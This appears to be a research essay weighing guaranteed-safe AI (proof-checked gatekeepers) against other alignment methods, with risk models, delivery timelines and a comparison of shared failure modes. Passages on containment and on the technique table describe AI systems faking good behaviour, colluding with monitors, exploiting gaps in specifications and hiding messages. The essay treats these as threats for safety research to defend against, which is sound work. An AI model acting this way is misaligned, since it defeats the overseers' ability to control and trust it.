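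The chance that formal work helps falls quickly with each condition it depends on. Suppose it can help only if the world is hard, the tools are finished in time, a developer agrees to use them and the world model is accurate enough. If the hard world has a probability of 20 per cent and each of the other three conditions has an independent 50 per cent chance, all four hold in 2.5 per cent of cases. If the model's rates left out those three conditions, including them would cut the risk reduction from the donor's extra unit of formal work from 0.15 points to about 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the other methods.

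Critics can also count the same problem twice. The model's rate of 1 already implies that a field devoted entirely to formal work would fail in 37 per cent of hard worlds. If that figure includes failures caused by late delivery and reluctant developers, critics should not subtract for them again. The other methods also depend on conditions, such as a developer's willingness to delay a release when an interpretability tool finds something alarming.

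Ladish accepts much of Yudkowsky's warning. He wants people to work on things that have to go right for humanity to survive, rather than on the most comfortable assumption. Any successful plan probably needs several things to go right, and someone can reasonably work on one of them without expecting the rest to happen. Commenters on his post reply that a card player knows which cards are left in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI could turn out well, so a plan that depends on one of them might ruin others that nobody has thought of.

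It makes sense to assume a hard world when deciding how to do formal work. A team building a gatekeeper should design it for the worlds where people would need it, even if those worlds are unlikely. *Which questions can't we punt* gives similar advice about strategy research that would matter only if AI can't do it for us in time. It says researchers should plan explicitly for those worlds rather than just discount the value of the work. But the number of people on the team has to depend on how likely the worlds are and how much leverage they offer. The same piece observes that a world can look much worse without offering more leverage.

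### Few people work on hard worlds

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the field resembles a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on getting an AI to report what it really knows, correctly realises that she is making no progress, and leaves for another area. Bob works on debate, soon gets small results, and keeps his funding. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those are the important ones. Companies strengthen the effect because a chief executive who wants to race will prefer whichever theory of safety seems compatible with racing.

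If Wentworth is right, the present split of research effort is weak evidence of how much hard worlds should get. But neglect raises the value of an extra researcher only if returns diminish within an approach. With the square-root returns discussed earlier, the best share at a p of 25 per cent is about 29 per cent rather than 6 per cent. That curve already accounts fully for the neglect of guaranteed-safe AI.

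A problem may also be neglected because it is intractable. Alice left because she was making no progress, and a funder who sees an empty field can't tell whether researchers avoided it out of bias or tried it and found it too hard. A reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* also predicts that progress will get harder further up its scale.

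Wentworth answers that some people do make headway on the hard problems, mostly those with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, and that the field recruits too few of them. Funders could test this. If such people joined and produced results that bore on an actual world model or specification, the earlier neglect would look like a mistake. Theorems alone wouldn't be enough, because formal researchers can also favor easier problems that produce visible results sooner, such as proving a phone's software correct rather than specifying what an AI must not do to a city.

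### Reasons to depart from expected value

Ordinary risk aversion is not a reason to count hard worlds for more than their probability. It matters when outcomes vary in size, as when someone prefers a certain £40 to an even chance of £100. If the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, cautious and bold people both want the lowest probability of catastrophe, which the formula already finds.

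A funder could instead want to avoid a high risk in any one world. The most extreme rule for doing this minimises risk in whichever world is worse. With the model's rates, it puts 77 per cent of effort into guaranteed-safe AI and leaves a 43 per cent risk in both the moderate and the hard world. In the three-world example, total risk nearly doubles, from 17.7 to 34.5 per cent. The rule gives the same answer even if the hard world has a one-in-a-million chance, which is hard to defend. It also cannot choose between splits once we include worlds that are out of reach, because catastrophe is then certain in the worst world under every split.

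A milder version of the rule treats a 60 per cent risk in one world as four times as bad as a 30 per cent risk, instead of twice as bad. Formal work then gets 42 per cent of effort, and total risk rises to 20.7 per cent. A funder who trusts the credences gains nothing from accepting those three extra percentage points of risk, so the rule makes sense only for someone who doubts the credences.

Uncertainty about p does not automatically favour hard worlds either. Risk in the model is linear in p, so a funder who thinks 10 and 40 per cent equally likely should act as if p were 25 per cent. But a funder who can't say how likely the values in that range are could reasonably choose the share that minimises the largest loss from being wrong about p. That share is about 9 per cent, and it keeps risk within 0.8 points of the lowest achievable for any p in the range.

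## Could it be ready before dangerous systems arrive?

The calculations of the best shares so far left out the delivery probability d, or at most included it in the rate at which formal work lowers risk. That probability depends on when guaranteed-safe AI becomes usable and when dangerous systems arrive, and people have been arguing about both dates for years.

In 2022 Dalrymple wrote down the first version of his plan, which he called the open agency architecture, and said it would take five to ten years, which meant finishing between 2027 and 2032. He recalls on The Cognitive Revolution that many people thought this was absurdly short. By his account, Conor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, expected it to take thirty to sixty years, which meant finishing between 2052 and 2082.

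Dalrymple still thinks the work is on schedule. In July 2026 the mathematical theory of world models was nearly written up, in a thesis due that September, and he expected the first useful tools at the end of 2027. But he said the plan "would need to have been ready now" to keep an extremely dangerous superintelligence from being deployed. He thought AI capable of catastrophic damage was at least a year away. The first tools could therefore arrive after the first dangerous systems, and people would still have to use those tools to build world models.

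In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI similarly judged that the whole field of alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it moved its main effort to policy and public communication. This judgment covers prosaic methods as well as proofs, so it gives little reason to move researchers from one to the other. It is mainly an argument for slowing AI down, which would also raise d.

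Forecasts about AI's skill at proofs have held up better. In 2024 Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe AI with Tegmark a year earlier, reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years, and those researchers were right. They also sketched a hopeful scenario in which people would adapt an AI model in 2025 to rewrite the world's software to be provably secure, and security holes would rapidly disappear, but that hasn't happened. Because progress has been so uneven, it helps to forecast proving, modelling the world and specifying safety separately rather than give a single date for guaranteed-safe AI.

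### Proving

A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof, and Lean is the best known. Somebody first has to rewrite the proof in a form the program accepts, including the obvious steps, and this used to take years. Fifteen people spent six years doing this for the Feit–Thompson theorem, which is one step towards the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of every finite collection of symmetries, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

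By August 2026 a team based mostly at Tsinghua University had used AI to formalise Feit–Thompson and three later theorems in seven months, in about a million lines of code. On 3 September, China Science Daily quoted one of the researchers as saying that a complete formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups was still an enormous distance away (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). The company Axiom Math released such a proof on 26 October. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines. That is roughly 350 times as many lines per day as the Tsinghua team wrote, although lines are a crude measure of progress. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) adds that the work exposed a problem in a published argument for one of the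 component theorems, which the team avoided by taking another route.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a similar jump. Mathematicians had expected formalising the proof to take years, but dozens of Claude agents finished it in 11 days. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, with only occasional instructions from the researcher in charge about what to do next. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded once they had a shared map of which statements depended on which, which let many agents work at once. ARIA's programme is building a proof database called Kolm to support similar large-scale collaboration on proofs about the physical world.

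Both projects started from proofs that people had already found, whereas a gatekeeper would need new ones. This is probably a minor obstacle, since AI now finds new proofs. Anthropic cites recent work on the Riemann hypothesis as an example.

The bigger difference is in the statement to be proved. No library contains a line stating that a plan for running a power grid is safe. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, which Lean's main library already contained, so Anthropic only had to confirm that its proof ended with that line.

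In practical projects, people's work is shifting from writing proofs to checking that the right thing has been proved. *libshrincs* (2026) presents a small cryptographic program, part of a signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin, with machine-checked proofs that it is correct and secure. Language models wrote most of the proofs, so human reviewers can focus on whether the definitions describe the intended scheme, the assumptions are reasonable and the theorem gives a useful bound. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends the same division of labour for overseeing AI in general, with people judging whether the statement is the right one and a machine checking the long argument behind it.

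A proof also covers only what someone chose to include. AI agents proved a compression program called lean-zip correct, and a tester then used Claude to test it with unusual inputs. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that two bugs turned up after 105 million runs, both in code outside the proof. That is a good result for a file compressor, but a hostile AI trying to get past a gatekeeper would look first at whatever the proof doesn't cover.

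### Modelling the world

Andrew Dickson, one of the approach's most thorough critics, begins with the example of the Perseverance Mars rover. NASA engineers used formal verification to show that the design of its landing computer was free of bugs. Their proof did not cover short circuits, defective transistors or whether the craft would land intact. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk.

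Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks a world model only moves the difficulty. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that developers would have to convince people that the model matches reality closely enough, instead of convincing them directly that the AI is safe. He would rather developers spent the time working out what could go wrong and why. He still wants formal verification in the portfolio, but he objects to exaggerated claims about it.

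Both critics use DNA synthesis as an example. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines that would refuse to make any DNA without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson points out that the proof would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over a period of years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell.

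*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that it would be enough to show that a virus cannot get into human cells, without predicting the course of the illness. A verifier could pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, because it may classify harmless things as dangerous but never the reverse. Relying on it would rule out some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that even this check is too hard today.

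Omohundro himself replied with a more modest proposal, in which the synthesis machine would check each order against a list of sequences that a biosafety board had approved. Proving that the machine follows its list requires no model of the human body, but the board has to do all the biological analysis in advance.

Hatfield-Dodds replied to Ammann's defence that it was "risible" to claim that anyone could produce sound overapproximations that are not vacuous. A bound is vacuous when it is true but excludes nothing of interest. To see how a bound can become vacuous, suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1. The most basic method for calculating with ranges puts x − x between −1 and 1, even though the answer is always 0, because it treats the two x's as if they could be different numbers. Over a long calculation, the ranges can grow so wide that the verifier can't rule out a disaster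 under any plan, and a gatekeeper that relied on it would block everything. Verifiers can narrow the ranges by tracking which quantities depend on each other, or by splitting the starting range into small pieces, but both take more computation.

So the disagreement is about whether a given system has a bound wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Power grids probably do, because engineers already plan for the largest sudden loss of supply. Ammann's other example, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation, is weaker. The simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has a certified limit on the error in those springs. The robot therefore shows that simple models can work well, but not that anyone can prove how wrong they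 might be.

Dickson also objects that a model needs detailed data about the starting state. Google scientists needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain. This is a serious problem for exact predictions, but less so for bounds. Dalrymple makes the same distinction on The Cognitive Revolution, saying that his kind of model couldn't forecast the weather 15 years ahead but might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent.

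Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann largely accepts this but argues that short periods are enough where a backup controller can take over. Shorter periods are easier to verify, but the next proof has to be ready sooner. Ammann's argument also requires a safe state to return to. A grid operator can often fall back on reserves, but nobody can recall a virus once it has spread.

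Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but adds that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee" but not of the design, which allows for the model being wrong.

Even if all of Ammann's replies are right, somebody has to do the modelling. Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with AI assistance, auditing a formal version of scientific knowledge about the Earth. A model of a single grid would need far fewer scientists. But in July 2026, more than two years after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared, there was still no world-modelling tool that anyone could try. Early in 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware", and another commenter replied that the field was barely a year old, a defence that has weakened with time.

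### Specifying what is safe

Hatfield-Dodds asks defenders of guaranteed-safe AI to write a safety specification for a biology laboratory that blocks dangerous outcomes without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, works on spreading engineered genes through wild populations and is also known for warning about engineered pandemics. Forbidding the techniques would stop his research, so the specification would have to permit them and distinguish good uses from bad.

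Experience in cryptography suggests that this kind of work is slow. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's proposals who used to work on provable security recalled that cryptographers took decades to find the right formal definitions for ideas that seem much simpler than safety. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, written in October 2025 by the editor of a newsletter on guaranteed-safe AI, is also cautious. It argues that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the world, and that a strong optimiser would find and exploit the flaws in any specification people wrote for human values or even for mechanical engineering.

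Ammann replies that a gatekeeper needs a list of conditions that one particular system must not enter, such as a frequency outside certain limits, rather than a definition of human values. AI can help by searching for surprising cases that the list allows. Constitutional AI also has to put people's intentions into words, but there it is harder to tell how a written principle will affect the model's behaviour.

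These points are reasonable, but even a narrow specification can take a lot of work. Dalrymple's example is the design of a protective face mask. Besides criteria for cost, weight and filtering efficiency, engineers would add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tie-breakers that they don't otherwise care about, such as making the surface as smooth as possible. The tie-breakers would make the answer unique, which would leave no room for hidden messages in the design.

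Hatfield-Dodds's most telling complaint is that advocates discuss closed, well-understood systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. A verified controller for a supply chain would be an achievement, but it wouldn't contain AI agents that do other work. So for d, "usable" has to mean usable on the jobs where people would need to contain a dangerous AI. Those jobs are harder to specify than most of the ones now under study.

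### The bet about a lock

The eighth proposal on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. A lock is a small, cheap object made of well-understood parts, and people have been trying to defeat locks for centuries. A proof would need a model of how the parts move, a specification of what counts as picking, and a verifier. Hatfield-Dodds called the project a "beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, saying he had argued that these projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted, betting $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

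Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless a formally verified lock design exists, the proof covers mechanical picking, and somebody has made at least three matching locks. If all three conditions are met, the bet runs for another year. Goldhaber then wins if experts make credible attempts to pick the lock and fail, for instance in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. The experts may study the design beforehand. The proof has to hold for at least a thousand different keys. If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if no expert makes a serious attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

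The odds suggest that Hatfield-Dodds was confident of winning. He risks ten dollars to win one, which makes sense only if he thought Goldhaber had less than about a 9 per cent chance. Goldhaber needed only to think his chance was higher than that, so he could have accepted while expecting to lose.

With less than four weeks left, nobody seems to have announced a verified design, let alone three locks, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win. If he wins because nobody tried, the result will show little about whether such a proof is possible. It will still be evidence about d, because delivery requires people to do the work, and the field that proposed the project will not have produced a lock by the two-year deadline.

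The discussion of the terms also raised the problem of how to define "picking". One commenter asked whether a purpose-built device that did something mechanically surprising would count. Another replied that any definition would have holes, and that finding a good one was a large part of the project. They left the question to an arbitrator, but a gatekeeper facing a hostile AI would have to settle it in advance.

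### The AI that makes the work cheap

Dickson grants that AI will help with proofs. But he thinks it will transform modelling and specification only once it is superintelligent, if then, and by that time the systems people wanted to contain would already exist. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves raised a similar worry in 2023, suggesting that turning tacit knowledge into formal code might need an AI about as capable as a person at everything.

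Ammann expects useful help much sooner. An AI assistant could suggest parts of a model, point out contradictions and invent cases that break a specification, much as existing assistants help programmers. People would still have to audit the result, since an untrustworthy assistant could build flaws into it. Ammann noted that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* later bet that AI would become far better than people at writing proofs before it became catastrophic.

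The optimists were right about proofs. AI can already formalise a 15,000-page argument in under a month, and no catastrophe has come with it. For world modelling, success depends on the time between AI that can draft good models and AI that needs to be contained. Suppose this gap is equally likely to be any length from zero to three years, and people need one to two years after the drafts are available to audit them, agree on specifications and install a gatekeeper. They then have a 50 per cent chance of finishing in time. The chance falls to 17 per cent if they need two to three years, and rises to 83 per cent if they need only six months.

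This calculation uses no calendar dates. If AI progress speeds up, the helpful AI and the dangerous AI both come sooner, but the people doing the auditing may not get any faster. Work done now is therefore most useful if it shortens the last stage. Goldhaber and Omohundro similarly urged people in 2024 to prepare for future AI tools rather than put large efforts into building systems with the tools available then. A team might spend a year on software that an AI could generate and verify in an afternoon two years later. By that reasoning, a researcher who works out what a grid's specification must contain, or how people can review a model too large for anyone to read, adds more to d than one who writes proofs by hand.

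### A value for d

We can make a first estimate by assuming that delivery and the arrival of dangerous systems are each equally likely at any point within a range of years. Dalrymple's forecast puts delivery between the start of 2027 and the start of 2032. One possible range for dangerous systems is 2027 to 2030. This is close to Dalrymple's remark that catastrophic capability was at least a year away, and to a 2024 forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Goldhaber and Omohundro drew on. Aschenbrenner expected human-level AI by 2027 and superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. A range that allows more time is 2027 to 2035.

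With the shorter range, dangerous AI arrives on average a year and a half into the five-year delivery period, so d is 1.5 / 5, or 0.30. With the longer range, there is a 5 in 8 chance that danger comes before 2032, and formal work then has an even chance of being first. There is a 3 in 8 chance that danger comes later, and formal work is then certain to be first:

d = 5/8 × 1/2 + 3/8 × 1 = 0.69

If delivery slips by one year, d falls from 0.30 to 0.13 with the shorter range and from 0.69 to 0.56 with the longer one. If instead the world delays dangerous AI by a year, d rises to 0.50 with the shorter range and 0.80 with the longer one. A slowdown would therefore help formal work more when time is short.

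These figures assume Dalrymple's forecast is right, and people who propose a plan tend to be optimistic about it. If Leahy's forecast is right instead, d is zero with either range. Giving Leahy a one in four chance of being right lowers 0.69 to 0.52 and 0.30 to about 0.23. The calculation also assumes the two dates are independent, although fast AI progress would bring both forward. ARIA has also since moved money away from the original plan.

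If both ranges for danger are equally likely and Leahy's view gets a quarter of the weight, d is 0.37. A reasonable range is 0.2 to 0.7, with a middle value of about 0.4. Almost all of the doubt comes from modelling and specification; slow proofs are no longer a good reason to expect failure.

### What late delivery does to the best share

So far the model has assumed that formal work lowers risk whenever people put effort into it. If it might arrive too late, the factor exp(−rate × x) applies only with probability d. With probability 1 − d the work achieves nothing, and the factor is 1. So we replace exp(−rate × x) with

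(1 − d) + d·exp(−rate × x)

and the probability of catastrophe becomes

R(x) = (1−p)·exp(−3(1−x))·[1 − d + d·exp(−0.2x)] + p·exp(−0.3(1−x))·[1 − d + d·exp(−x)]

Consider the first small amount of effort that moves into formal work. In the hard world it gains d times the formal rate of 1, and loses 0.3 because the other methods shrink. If d is 0.3 the two cancel. In the moderate world the move does harm, because it takes people from methods that work. So **if d is 0.3 or lower, no credence in the hard world justifies any formal work**, not even certainty. For higher values of d, the threshold for p is the point where the gain in the hard world balances the loss in the moderate one:

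0.74·p·(d − 0.3) = 0.05·(1−p)·(3 − 0.2d)

| Delivery probability (d) | Threshold for p | Best share at p = 25% | at p = 40% | at p = 50% | at p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 6% | 26% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 0% | 9% | 19% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 19% |
| 0.3 | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Solving the same equation for d gives the threshold above which any formal work is justified. If p is 25 per cent, the middle estimate, d must be above 0.87. If p is 40 per cent, the top of the plausible range, d must be above 0.59. The middle estimate of d, 0.4, is too low in both cases.

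However, a wrong choice at the present scale would add fairly little risk. With p at 25 per cent and d at 0.5, keeping 5 per cent of effort in formal work instead of none raises the risk in the moderate and hard worlds from 22.3 to 22.7 per cent.

The table may also be too harsh, because it could count lateness twice. If the original formal rate of 1 already allowed for late delivery, the rate for work that arrives in time should be higher.

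Suppose the rate is 2 and d is 0.7. A field devoted to proofs would then fail in 39 per cent of hard worlds, about as often as in the original model. But the threshold falls to 15 per cent, and the best share when p is 25 per cent rises from zero to 14 per cent. If d is 0.4, the threshold is 28 per cent, and the best share is zero when p is 25 per cent and 10 per cent when p is 40 per cent. The value of the first researchers depends on d multiplied by the rate, so a method that would work very well if it arrived can deserve some effort even when it will probably be late.

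The formula also treats d as fixed, although a larger programme might finish sooner. Suppose, very generously, that d starts at 0.5 and rises by one percentage point for every extra point of alignment effort, so that a 50 per cent share makes delivery in time certain. With the original rates and a p of 40 per cent, the best share is still zero. At a p of 50 per cent, the best share rises from about 1 per cent with d fixed to 50 per cent, because only a very large programme would be sure to finish in time. Extra effort is unlikely to raise d nearly that fast, since much of the remaining work is deciding what to model and what to forbid, and more researchers may not make those decisions much faster.

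## Would it fail in the same conditions as other approaches?

Even if guaranteed-safe AI arrives in time, it prevents a catastrophe only if it works where the other approaches fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), all current techniques for managing AI risk have flaws, but layering them can give much stronger protection. Layering helps less if the layers tend to fail together.

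Suppose the other approaches together fail with probability 60 per cent, and guaranteed-safe AI fails with probability 80 per cent. If the two failures are independent, both happen with probability 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent. Adding guaranteed-safe AI then lowers the risk by 12 percentage points. If the failures are correlated, the probability of both is

ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Here a and b are the two failure probabilities and r is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent. If r is 0.5, the probability that both fail is 57.8 per cent, and the benefit shrinks to about 2 percentage points.

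Guaranteed-safe AI still works 20 per cent of the time in this example, but in nearly nine tenths of those cases the other approaches would now have worked anyway. At a correlation of 0.61, they would have worked in all of those cases, so guaranteed-safe AI adds nothing. If it worked only when the others failed, it would raise the chance that at least one approach works by the full 20 percentage points.

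Safety engineers compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, because an accident happens only when the holes line up. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thinks of guaranteed-safe AI as a few more slices, which makes "guaranteed" the wrong word for it. Nobody can measure how much the weaknesses of different alignment methods overlap, because the failures that matter most haven't happened yet. Researchers can only work out what would make each method fail and look for causes that several methods share.

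### Two safety systems at a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) discusses Britain's Sizewell B power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim they contain no mistakes. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

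Two complex programs tend to fail together because some situations are difficult for both, so engineers can't just multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail. But a very simple system might be perfect, in the sense that it never fails in a way that matters. It either has a dangerous fault or it doesn't, and one failure of the complex system is no evidence about which. Littlewood and Rushby prove that if engineers knew the chance that the complex system fails on a given occasion, and the chance that the simple one has a fault, they could multiply the two to get an upper limit on the chance that both fail on that occasion.

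A small proof checker next to a large neural network is a similar pair, which is encouraging for gatekeepers. But a valid proof doesn't make a system perfect in this sense, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby argue that any remaining dependence comes from causes that affect both systems, such as a shared part or a misunderstanding of the safety requirements. They give these causes a probability C and assume that both systems then fail. With a and b now standing for the two chances in their proof, the risk is at most

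C + (1 − C) × a × b

For a reactor, they suggest a C of one in 100,000. If a is one in 1,000 and b is one in 100, common causes make up half of the total. Nobody could defend a figure that small for AI. In the example at the start of this section, the correlation would be 0.5 if C were 55 per cent and the failures were otherwise independent.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) note that an assessor's beliefs about the two systems may still depend on each other. For instance, an assessor who sees the complex system fail a test may start to doubt that the designers understood the requirements for either system.

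### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai look for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques. Three of these are reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version that uses AI feedback, and debate. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. Representation engineering strengthens or weakens patterns of activity in a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined results. The seventh technique is Bengio's Scientist AI.

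Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Developers might be unwilling or unable to bear the safety tax, the extra cost or lost performance that a safety method imposes. AI might become extremely capable or improve suddenly. Models might learn early in training to fake good behaviour. They might collude with the AI systems that monitor them. Narrow training might make a model misbehave broadly, as in emergent misalignment. Judging work might be little easier than doing it. A model might behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

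In the table, ✗ means the technique has a real chance of failing in that condition, ✓ means the condition poses no particular problem for it, and ? means the answer is unclear.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
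| Weak-to-strong | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

The three cheapest training methods, in the top rows, share five weaknesses. All three fit into the usual way of building language models and need a person or an AI to judge a model's output. People can't give accurate feedback on answers far beyond their knowledge. An AI judge can keep up with gradual progress, but a sudden jump in capability could leave it much weaker than the model it judges. A developer who used all three methods would therefore have much less protection than three methods with separate weaknesses would provide.

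Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Theoretical results suggest that honest debaters can win, so a debate might expose a model that is faking good behaviour. Representation engineering might suppress the "evil" personas behind emergent misalignment, and it doesn't rely on a second AI that could collude. Together, they leave only dangerous generalisation uncovered. Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable model trained through debate, so they want much more research on how to build debate into standard language model training. If debate helps, developers could add representation engineering as a further layer.

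Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses in the table but a high safety tax. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to divide up every task. They suggest that publicly funded projects, which would face less competitive pressure, could pursue these methods.

The contrast looks sharper in the table than in the reasoning behind it. Dung and Mai accept that AI systems working on separate parts of a task might deceive people or collude, yet their table gives iterated amplification a ✓ for both. Changing those two marks would give it four weaknesses instead of two, close to the five for human feedback. In the text, they also count high capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, since even a chatbot without goals could manipulate people if it were superintelligent.

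Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It doesn't estimate how likely each condition is. The safety-tax column needs different treatment from the others, because a method that nobody adopts offers no protection under any condition. For example, representation engineering and Scientist AI together cover all seven conditions in the analysis, but if developers reject Scientist AI because of its safety tax, only representation engineering is left, and it is weak against deception.

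### The missing row

The seven techniques don't include a proof-based gatekeeper. Scientist AI is the closest, but its safety comes from the AI having no goals, whereas a gatekeeper's designers assume that the AI may be hostile. In a footnote, Dung and Mai warn that even a mathematical guarantee of safety can fail to prevent a catastrophe. The formal definition of safety could be too narrow, or a provably safe system could perform so poorly that nobody uses it.

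We can fill in the missing row ourselves, but the answers depend on who writes the world model and the specification.

| Gatekeeper | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the model and specification | ✗ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ✓ |
| AI drafts them | ✗ | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

If people write the world model and specification, the AI's character matters very little, since a valid proof holds no matter who found it. Guaranteed-safe AI therefore gets a ✓ for deception, emergent misalignment and generalisation. Collusion isn't a problem because the proof checker is a short, ordinary program. Capability gets a question mark because a sudden jump could make AI too capable for any container to hold, or leave people too little time to finish the world model. Judging also gets a question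 mark because specifications aren't easy to check, although proofs are.

When AI drafts the model and specification, four of the ticks become question marks. A deceptive assistant could leave a gap in the world model for another copy of itself to use later. An assistant whose good behaviour didn't generalise might write software honestly but still write misleading specifications. People could catch these problems in an audit, but the protection would then depend on the audit as well as the proof. Without AI drafts, though, guaranteed-safe AI would probably arrive too late.

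### Interpretability

Gatekeepers and interpretability share the fewest failure conditions. Dung and Mai point out that representation engineering could fail if dangerous behaviour doesn't correspond to any stable pattern inside a network. This wouldn't affect a gatekeeper, because it doesn't rely on knowing what the AI believes or wants. Conversely, interpretability might still catch a chatbot that manipulates people, a danger for which nobody can write a specification.

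Both approaches require people to have concepts for whatever is dangerous. Someone who looks inside a network has to recognise a pattern as a plan to cause harm, and someone who builds a world model has to include the route by which the harm would happen. If an AI found a route that nobody had imagined, both might miss it. This is a small worry for a power grid, because engineers understand its physics well, but a larger one for biology or persuasion.

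Littlewood and Rushby mention a similar case, the 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. A poor algorithm for removing false spikes from sensor readings caused the accident, and that software had no independent backup. Bad readings can cause errors in every system that uses them, even if the systems interpret them differently. A mistaken description of the world could likewise cause errors in several safety methods.

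The overlap in failure conditions would be much larger for the branch of guaranteed-safe AI that extracts a readable policy from a network and proves properties of that policy. If the extraction were wrong, the proof would be about the wrong policy.

### Oversight

People judge arguments in debate and specifications when using a gatekeeper. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people judge specifications. They showed 62 people specifications for a team of robots in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some of those plans could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

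Participants usually recognised good specifications, but when a specification allowed the team to lose, they misjudged it more often than not. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were overconfident. Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, English text or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. The specifications had at most 49 symbols, far fewer than one for a city's power supply would need.

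Most participants were members of the public with brief training, so ARIA's reviewers should do better, especially with software that searches for surprising cases. But the tendency to approve bad specifications is a concern for a gatekeeper, because a specification that is too loose can allow a disaster, while one that is too strict only blocks useful work. Verification tools don't catch this kind of mistake because, as *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out, they apply whatever property the user wrote, even if the user misunderstood it.

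AI can help with specifications, but it makes similar mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on turning 581 programming problems into formal specifications. A simple example is finding the first place where a number appears in a sorted list. If the specification leaves out the word "first", a program that returns any matching place can still come with a valid proof. The best model wrote faithful specifications for 77.8 per cent of the problems, and the other leading models for 51 to 58 per cent. The models often failed to specify problems for which they could write correct code.

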